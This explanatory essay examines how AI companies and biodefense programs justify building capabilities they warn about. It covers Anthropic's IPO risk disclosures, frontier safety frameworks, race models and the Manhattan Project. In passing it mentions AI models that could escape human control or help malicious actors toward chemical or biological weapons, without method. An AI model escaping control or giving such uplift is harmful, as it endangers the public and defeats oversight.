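# How safety-branded organizations justify and govern building the capabilities they warn about

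## Organizations that warn about what they build

Organizations in several fields tell the public that a technology could do catastrophic harm, and then build it. Biodefense laboratories make samples of the germs their governments fear. Virologists have altered viruses to spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Intelligence agencies stockpile software flaws that attackers could use, while advising companies on how to keep attackers out. AI companies train models that they say could help someone make a weapon or could escape human control. Most of these organizations cite the danger itself as a reason for the work. Some of them may be right, but outsiders have trouble judging which, because organizations tend to make similar arguments whether their reasons are good or merely convenient.

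On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission so that it could sell shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and outside it, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built and ran it without appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). That wording is more guarded than the headlines, but Anthropic was blunter elsewhere. It stated that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons, and it conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's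 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

In the same document, Anthropic seeks money to build more of the technology. It acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI, and that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders presented their worry as a qualification for building the technology, saying they had started the company in large part "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The warnings did not deter investors, and Anthropic closed the offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

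The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing prove less about what its leaders believe than their length suggests, because US law obliges any company going public to disclose what could hurt its investors, and a company loses little by listing one more danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, and Mills put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Mills found the section unusually candid, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little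 about the risks to the rest of the population. Statements that no law required are better evidence of belief. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

In June 2026, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both published papers calling for a global slowdown in advanced AI development. Within the same fortnight, both companies released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*.

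### Which organizations and which capabilities

A *safety-branded organization* is one that cites protection against a danger as a main reason it exists, and that gains trust, staff or money from that claim. Anthropic gains all three. It courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, according to Ortutay. It had an AI safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A state biodefense laboratory also qualifies, though its money comes from a legislature. "Branded" means that other people rely on the claim and would have reason to feel cheated if it were false, and is not meant as an accusation.

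A *warned-of capability* is one that an organization builds and also says could cause grave harm, such as an enhanced pathogen, an attack tool or a very capable AI model. The term doesn't cover everything in a dangerous field. A laboratory that warns of pandemics and makes vaccines is building a defense, but if it makes a more contagious strain to test a vaccine against, it has built a warned-of capability. Much of this work is *dual-use research*, whose results can serve both protection and attack. Researchers' good intentions often don't change that, because the strain or software works the same way whoever uses it.

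Outsiders face similar problems in judging a virus laboratory and a software company with a trillion-dollar valuation. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability can spread it, so the organization has a respectable reason for secrecy, but that secrecy also hides poor decisions. Nearly all such organizations can point to a rival who might build the capability first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument in September 2026, when he said "We can't pause" because China won't, in remarks that appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Most of the people best able to judge the hazard also work on it for a living, and they usually have a career, a budget or a shareholding that depends on what they conclude.

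The differences between these fields matter when one borrows lessons from another. A state agency answers to ministers and legislators and can classify its work by law, while a company answers to its board and shareholders and can lose its business to a competitor within a year. Companies also have a profit motive that government virologists mostly lack, although prestige and grant money can have a similar effect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop biological agents in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a biodefense program must be able to justify its purpose legally. No comparable treaty covers training AI models or writing attack software. The harms also differ in size and in how reversible they are. After an attack tool leaks, a software company can patch the flaw, at least for customers who install the patch,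 but nobody can recall a contagious virus. People disagree about where a very capable AI model falls on that scale, and those who place it closer to the virus will want much stricter rules.

### Reasons, decisions and dissent

Every case calls for examining three things. The first is the *rationale*, the reason an organization gives in public for building a capability it has warned about. In a typical example, Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", meaning that a careful company at the front can push its rivals into better practices. Another common rationale is the *counterfactual argument*, which holds that someone will build the capability anyway, so it is better that a careful organization does. A rationale deserves assessment on its merits, but it is weak evidence of how the organization decided, because the people who wrote it may not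 have made the decision and may have written it afterwards.

The internal process needs separate attention: who proposes a project, who reviews it, who decides, who can veto it, and who can overrule or replace the person holding the veto. A review board that can only advise is easy to mistake for one that can refuse, because the difference shows only when the board objects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people who can elect most of the company's board, alongside a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Whether the trust could stop a project depends on how those two powers interact.

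How an organization treats people who object also matters. Dissenters inside an organization are among the few people who have seen the work and have a motive to criticize it, and they often give something up by speaking, which gives their testimony some weight. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". A resignation like this does not settle who is right, since a thoughtful person can overestimate or underestimate a risk. The organization's response is more informative. Its leaders can answer the objection, change course, ignore the objection or punish the person who made it. Silence among staff is hardest to interpret, because those who agree with a decision and those who fear for their jobs are equally quiet.

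### Restraint and the power to bind oneself

*Restraint* means not building, delaying, limiting or withholding a capability even though doing so hurts the organization's own interests. By this definition, a company that postpones a product because it keeps crashing has not shown restraint, even if the press release mentions safety. A *rationalization* is a reason that an organization would give whatever the evidence showed, so it does not guide the decision it defends. A rationalization can be true. For example, a rival might really build the capability anyway. But citing the rival is still a rationalization if the organization would have gone ahead even after learning that no rival existed, and would then have found a different reason.

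One way to guard against this is to name a *stop condition*, a situation specified in advance in which the organization says it will halt or delay. For example, a laboratory might promise to suspend an experiment if the virus begins to spread through the air between animals. Outsiders may still doubt the promise. A *credible commitment* is a promise they have reason to believe because breaking it would harm the promiser, be visible or be beyond the promiser's control.

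The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how such promises work in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that strength in a negotiation can come from "the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit achieves nothing if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At $17,000 the buyer would then gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so they would be better off walking away. The same holds at every price above $16,000, because the gain on the house is always less than $4,000. The seller can therefore see that $16,000 is now the buyer's real limit.

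Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only as long as the person who can waive it refuses to. As an everyday example of a commitment that could not be waived, Schelling cited a Yale rule that instructors could not change a course grade once they had recorded it, so students had no reason to plead with them.

Unlike a commitment made in bargaining, a safety commitment mostly needs to bind the organization's own future self, which will have a finished product, impatient investors and a rival in the news. In a short 1993 retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling mentioned that he had been applying self-commitment to self-management. His essay *The intimate contest for self-command* opens with the passage in Homer where Ulysses learns that he must have his crew tie him up if he wants to hear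 the Sirens and live. In Homer's story, the crew also have orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, because Ulysses expects to argue persuasively for it and wants them to ignore him.

Several of Schelling's practical points apply directly to these organizations. Pledging a reputation works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. Vague limits are nearly as damaging as secrecy, because everyone involved in enforcing them will prefer to decide that nobody has crossed the line. In Schelling's example, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because it had never fixed the baseline amounts, no one could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement was hard to take seriously. Schelling also observed that a party backing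 down wants an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". An organization that wants to get past its own stop condition is in a similar position, and will find it easier to reinterpret the condition than to admit breaking it.

Organizations have good reasons not to bind themselves tightly. Schelling warned that fixed positions can produce an unwanted deadlock, and a safety rule written early in a fast-moving field may turn out to measure the wrong thing. An organization can revise a commitment honestly, but distinguishing an honest revision from a dishonest one requires evidence from before the change, such as a record of what the organization had said would lead it to change the commitment.

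### Frontier models and safety frameworks

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers make one by training a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values, on an enormous quantity of text, computer code and other data until it predicts the data well. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Programmers don't write the resulting abilities by hand. Developers can roughly forecast that a larger model will be better overall, but they have to test it to find out whether it can break into a computer network or guide someone through making a toxin. An AI company may therefore discover a dangerous ability in a model it has already built for other purposes, whereas a virologist who sets out to make a virus more transmissible has chosen that trait.

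The industry's main response is the *frontier safety framework*, an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as giving a person with little training serious help toward making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for these abilities during development. If a model comes close to having one, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that block certain requests. Some frameworks also state what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready in time. A firm promise to halt at that point would be a stop condition in the full sense.

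These documents are weak commitments by Schelling's standard, because the company generally writes the framework, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can amend the text. That leaves it close to a house buyer who has made the bet with himself. Publishing the framework does add some pressure, since a company that recruited staff and customers on a promise of caution risks losing some of them if it visibly breaks that promise. The risk is smaller when the test results are confidential or the thresholds are loose enough to argue over.

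### Sincerity is a separate question

Debates about these organizations often turn to whether their leaders mean what they say, and some critics doubt it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the AI companies' warnings in September 2026 by describing a long history of technology firms "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts against state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If his account is accurate, it is a fair reason to distrust OpenAI's public statements, but weaker evidence about whether its researchers are sincere, since they do not run the lobbying.

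Many of the researchers seem entirely sincere. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, backed him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A cynic would seem to have little to gain from writing this about an employer that was preparing to sell shares. Yet his statement doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic could halt a project, or what would make them do it. Sincere people can rationalize, and they may be especially prone to it here, because someone convinced that they are careful will easily believe that the work is safer in their hands than in a rival's.

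A company whose managers care nothing for public safety could still behave well if an inspector with full access could close the plant. Outsiders would have better grounds for trusting that company than for trusting a devoted team that answers only to itself. Lending works in a similar way. Schelling noted that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden but allows them to borrow money or sign a contract. A bank that can take a borrower to court does not need to judge the borrower's character.

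## The arguments for building it and when they hold

Five arguments come up repeatedly when organizations explain why they build what they warn about. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work), listed several of them. It urged AI companies to say which ones they relied on and to name "specific, verifiable observations" that would make them consider stopping. That request is fair for any of the five, because each depends on factual claims that could turn out to be false.

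### Five arguments and their weak points

The counterfactual argument holds that someone will build the capability anyway, so an organization that stays out prevents no harm and may as well go ahead. The usual problem with this argument is that it ignores timing. If a capability arrives in two years instead of ten, regulators and safety researchers lose eight years of preparation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This is decent evidence that somebody would keep trying, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed soon, since a small program may depend on copying the leaders. Better evidence would be how long rivals took to match earlier breakthroughs, and whether they were already pursuing the same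 approach before the leader showed that it worked.

Some organizations go further and argue that a rival would do it worse. They reason that someone will lead the field, that the leader's caution affects how things turn out, and that they are more cautious than whoever would lead in their place, so they should try to lead. The claim to be more cautious is the easiest to doubt, because the organization is judging itself, and what matters is how it would behave in a close race with a product ready to ship. If five rivals each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Useful evidence would include delays that cost the organization money while its competitors went ahead, or an inspector's comparison of several companies against the same standard.

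The defensive argument is that attackers may obtain a capability and defenders can't prepare for it without a working example, so defenders should build one. Biodefense laboratories reason this way about pathogens. The second premise often fails because defenders could learn the same thing from a harmless relative of the pathogen or a smaller AI model. Some AI researchers reply that they need large models to learn how to control still larger ones. As the 2023 post noted, this works only if the larger models are coming soon anyway, so it depends on the counterfactual argument. An outsider judging the claim would want examples of defenses that people built from the dangerous version and could not have built from a safer one.

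A fourth argument is that governments and competitors listen mainly to organizations at the frontier, so a careful organization there will use its influence to make everyone safer, and that this gain exceeds the harm from pushing the technology forward. Anthropic's "race to the top" is one version. The premise that the organization will use its influence this way is fragile, because a rule strict enough to matter would probably also burden the organization. Good evidence includes its lobbying record, especially on bills that would have bound it, and whether rivals copied its expensive safety practices or only the cheap ones.

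Finally, an organization may argue that it should build the technology because the expected benefits, such as curing diseases and making people richer, exceed the expected harms. But the usual choice is between building now and building later, when people may know how to do it more safely, and this argument compares building with never building. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will want it quickly. But even if AI would prevent every one of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. The argument for building now therefore depends on whether delay would reduce the risk that much, and evidence about how fast safety research is progressing matters more than further evidence of the benefits. Consent is also an issue, because most of the people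 who would bear the risk have no say in the decision.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

A calculation with illustrative figures shows what the first two arguments require. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless organization leads the field and 15% if a careful one does. Without a new entrant, a careless organization is certain to lead. If a careful organization enters, it has a 20% chance of taking the lead. The risk with entry is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% = 27%, so entry cuts the risk by 3 percentage points.

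But the entrant also attracts investment to the field, shows rivals what is possible and gives them someone to beat. If this speeds up the race enough to add 4 percentage points of risk, the total rises to 31%. The world would then have been slightly safer if the careful organization had stayed out, even though it was twice as safe as its rival.

In general:

change in risk = a − q × (R − r)

Here *a* is the risk that entry adds by speeding up the race, *q* is the probability that entry replaces a careless leader with a careful one, *R* is the risk under the careless leader, and *r* is the risk under the careful one. Entry leaves total risk unchanged when a = q × (R − r), which is 3 points in the example. If entry adds 4 points through speed, the entrant needs at least a 27% chance of replacing the careless leader to avoid raising total risk, because 4 ÷ 15 is about 0.27.

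| Illustrative case | Risk removed by better leadership | Risk added by speed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 points | 4 points | +1 point |
| Entrant has a 0.4 chance of changing the leader | 6 points | 4 points | −2 points |
| Risk under the entrant is 25%, not 15% | 1 point | 4 points | +3 points |
| Entry barely speeds up the race | 3 points | 1 point | −2 points |

Because the formula multiplies *q* by the difference in care, overestimates of the two compound. An organization that overestimates both by 50% will believe that its leadership removes 6.75 points of risk, when the true figure is 3. It will then go ahead in the starting case, wrongly believing that it should.

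The influence argument adds another term, the reduction in risk if the entrant's example and lobbying make every company safer. In the starting case, this reduction would have to exceed 1 point for entry to do more good than harm. Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, and *a* is probably the hardest because it requires guessing how fast rivals would have moved without the competition. The calculation also has to be redone as circumstances change. An organization that did harm by entering may still do good by staying, because quitting would not undo the acceleration it has already caused.

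### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Most people distrust this defense because a hired killer could use it too. But Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he had to determine whether the consequences really would be the same if the scientist refused.

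Glover thought that asking "what if everyone did that?" was no help, because a fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the equally qualified person waiting to take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused, so the question gives the scientist no new reason to refuse.

Glover found a better reply in side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do something useful instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Accepting the job makes the field somewhat more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle makes it somewhat less so. Someone who refuses can also criticize weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover considered a scientist who takes the job in order to hold the research back by working slowly, and warned that habitual bad faith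 at work is hard to keep out of the rest of one's life. Some side effects, which Glover called spirals, reinforce themselves. When a currency loses buyers, for example, confidence falls and more buyers leave.

An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might still do little harm by accepting. Glover contrasted such people with Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would have attracted wide attention. A leading AI company is much closer to Russell's position. Investors and graduates take its entry as a sign that the work is respectable, and its withdrawal would be front-page news around the world. The excuse is therefore weakest for leading AI companies, which are also the organizations that use it most prominently.

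Glover also considered harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no villager can detect what any single bandit did, yet they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same principle, a company that slightly speeds up a race can't dismiss its contribution on the grounds that the race would have been fast anyway.

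Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover named this attitude after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way but doubted the principle, since others may suffer as a result. Some critics of AI companies similarly hold that nobody should race to build something that could kill everyone, even to improve the odds, so no value of *q* would change their minds. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's essay, describes a problem for those who do rely on consequences. If people generally came to accept harmless-seeming exceptions, many would use specious versions of the argument to justify terrible behavior.

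### What a race does to careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of a race in which competitors respond to one another, unlike Glover's scientist, who decides alone. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

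In the simplest version, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose a team trims its precautions by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The two effects balance at:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams, but five teams still face a 60% chance.

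Adding a team always increases the danger when every team knows every other team's capability. It can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. So the model gives a careful newcomer a reason to hesitate in most conditions, but not all.

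Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster, but each skimps on safety because the others might. This matters for the 15% figure in the earlier calculation, because an organization that is cautious today may become less so in a close race. The model leaves out a lot, including regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, binding agreements and differences in values between teams. Its percentages are not forecasts, but the model shows how teams acting in good faith can still fail to prevent a disaster.

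*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race indefinitely when the risk is low and stop racing when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. The results probably differ because a team acting alone uses that knowledge to decide how much safety it must give up to win, while firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need it to catch cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder such agreements.

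In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An experimental game is very different from company decision-making, but the finding suggests that a careful company that takes the lead may overlook the risk of pushing its rivals toward unsafe development.

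### Judging one's own case

Much of the case for building depends on what an organization believes about itself, and experiments give some reason to distrust such beliefs even in honest people. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of students acted as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same case file, guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle. When the students knew their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. A researcher who joins an AI company and then studies the dangers is in a similar position to the students who knew their roles before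 reading, but with a salary and shares at stake.

People can also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let students choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, a stranger got $1 if the student took $6 and $5 if the student took $5, and 74% of students chose the even split. In another version, the stranger's payments were hidden, but students could click a button to see them at no charge. In that version, 44% never clicked, and when the hidden payments were the same as in the basic version, only 37% chose the even split. The groups were small, with fewer than 40 people choosing in each. Any organization that can decide not to run a test faces a similar temptation.

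The evidence is weaker that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2013) asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin cream. When it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they divided by political outlook more sharply than people who were bad with numbers. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a large preregistered replication, publishing their analysis plan beforehand, and did not find this sharper division. None of these experiments involved people who build dangerous technology, so although they are a reason to want outside checks, they don't prove that any particular organization is biased.

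### When the German bomb threat ended

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when the reason for building something no longer holds. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) called that fear "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed".

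Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, left when that reason disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, written about 40 years later, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in 1944, when it became evident to him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos accused him of spying. Rotblat easily refuted the charge, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

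Rotblat asked why other scientists who had joined mainly because of Germany did not leave too. The most common reason he heard was strong scientific curiosity about whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He added that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

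These are one man's recollections, and they may flatter him because he left. Still, of the reasons he recalls, the war with Japan was a new one, and possibly a good one, but it called for a new decision that weighed the likely harms again. Curiosity and career worries had been there all along and had nothing to do with Germany. For people motivated mainly by these, the German threat had become a rationalization by the end of 1944, even if it had been a good reason in 1942.

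A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report six months after Rotblat left and a month after Germany surrendered. They said they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war. The intelligence that persuaded Rotblat in 1944 had either not reached them or not convinced them, and a stop condition is of little use if the people who care about it can't find out when it has been met.

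Franck and colleagues opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Otherwise, they warned, an arms race would begin, and other countries might catch up within eight to ten years. They also answered the argument that taxpayers would want a return on their money by pointing out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas that it had not used. But they did not propose to stop work, and they gave a new reason to continue. If international control proved impossible, they argued, the country should delay revealing the bomb so that it could build up a larger stockpile first.

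A panel of scientists advising the government disagreed with the Franck Report and concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) how military censors marked up the report in ink. Among other changes, they blotted out a full sentence directly after the passage about the fear of Germany.

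### The AI employees' request

AI researchers have more freedom to speak than the bomb scientists did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to pace the whole field.

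The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), whose title gives the first-day signature count, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement. Some coverage overstated the request. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the signatories asked only for the means to slow it later.

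Even so, people who run leading AI companies made a large concession by endorsing the view that competition discourages any one company from slowing down and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. That view is hard to reconcile with asking the public to rely on one company's caution. If competition already keeps a careful company from slowing down, the careful leader in the calculation above may be less careful than it hopes to be.

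The signatories did not concede that their companies should slow down now, or that they had been wrong to join the race. They did not address how much their own companies add to the pressure, which is the *a* in the formula. They also did not name a condition for stopping, or promise to accept a slower pace once the tools exist. A company under this pressure can still slow down alone if it is willing to lose money and fall behind its rivals. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the problem more precisely in a personal comment on the statement, writing that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally".

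Signing risked little, because no company would lose its place in the race if the slowdown applied to everyone. The request is still some evidence that the companies don't value the race only as an excuse, since a company that did would have little reason to ask the government to end it, unless it expected the government to refuse. What the companies do without the government is therefore better evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

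Washington soon took a different approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The companies can therefore still cite the same competitive pressure, and they can still take up Schulman's suggestion.

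## Secret US biodefense projects

A week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the United States had been secretly copying the main steps an enemy would take to build a germ arsenal. The article, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), described a model germ bomb, a small germ factory and a plan to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials told the reporters that the government needed the work to understand the threat. This reason was also relevant to whether the work was legal under the treaty banning biological weapons.

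### The treaty's purpose test

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 187 member states, according to *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The first clause of Article I lets members make or keep germs and toxins only if a protective or other peaceful purpose justifies the type and amount. The second forbids munitions and other equipment "designed" to spread them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

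The germ clause allows a laboratory to grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker, 2004) explains that the drafters wanted a definition that new technology would not make obsolete. But the bacteria may be identical in both cases. A ton of anthrax is far more than anyone needs to test a vaccine, but if a laboratory has only a gram, an observer has to judge what the scientists intend, and the treaty provides no inspectors to investigate. The Soviet Union and Iraq both insisted that their large weapons programs were defensive.

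Britain's stricter 1969 draft would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out. Milton Leitenberg recounts this history in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* and describes a problem with judging research by intent. In 1970 he studied whether anyone could tell offensive research from defensive research, and found that how people judged a single experiment depended largely on what they already believed about the country's whole program. Outsiders form that belief partly from the experiments, so the reasoning is circular.

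Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto, two critics of the Pentagon, reviewed 329 military biotechnology projects from 1980 to 1986. They picked out 86 that seemed most offensive, including 23 that they thought could help produce germs that defeat vaccines. Leitenberg pointed out that any biodefense manager would answer that one has to know how a vaccine might fail before trusting it.

American policy left the line between defensive and offensive research vague too. President Nixon gave up the US germ weapons program in 1969, but the order implementing his decision still allowed research into the offensive aspects of germs where defenses required it. A 1975 White House memorandum permitted "vulnerability studies" but, according to Tucker, did not authorize creating new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess threats. In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main biodefense laboratory,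 told Congress that the treaty clearly prohibited efforts to make germs more virulent.

Because the treaty has no inspections, its members agreed in 1986 and 1991 to send one another yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. The declarations depend on each country's honesty, but a government that leaves something out risks embarrassment if the omission becomes public.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

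The CIA ran Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs. Its officers tried to obtain one and failed, so the agency had a replica built without a fuse and some other parts, and the contractor Battelle tested it with a harmless substitute for the germs. CIA lawyers approved the project because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had begun, and some of President Clinton's aides worried that the benefits did not justify the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no treaty violation, and the work went ahead.

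Officials reopened the question after the tests ended, and this time they disagreed. A State Department official argued that the treaty banned building even part of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Enemark made the textual case for that view in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. The weapons clause has no exception for protective purposes, and "designed" describes an object, not its owner's plans. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. A US statute, by contrast, exempts delivery systems held for peaceful purposes, and Enemark suggested that officials may have relied on that difference. The strict reading fits the treaty better. Under it, a country also cannot justify assembling every component of a weapon by calling each one defensive. The CIA never accepted that reading, but it ended the project in Clinton's last year in office.

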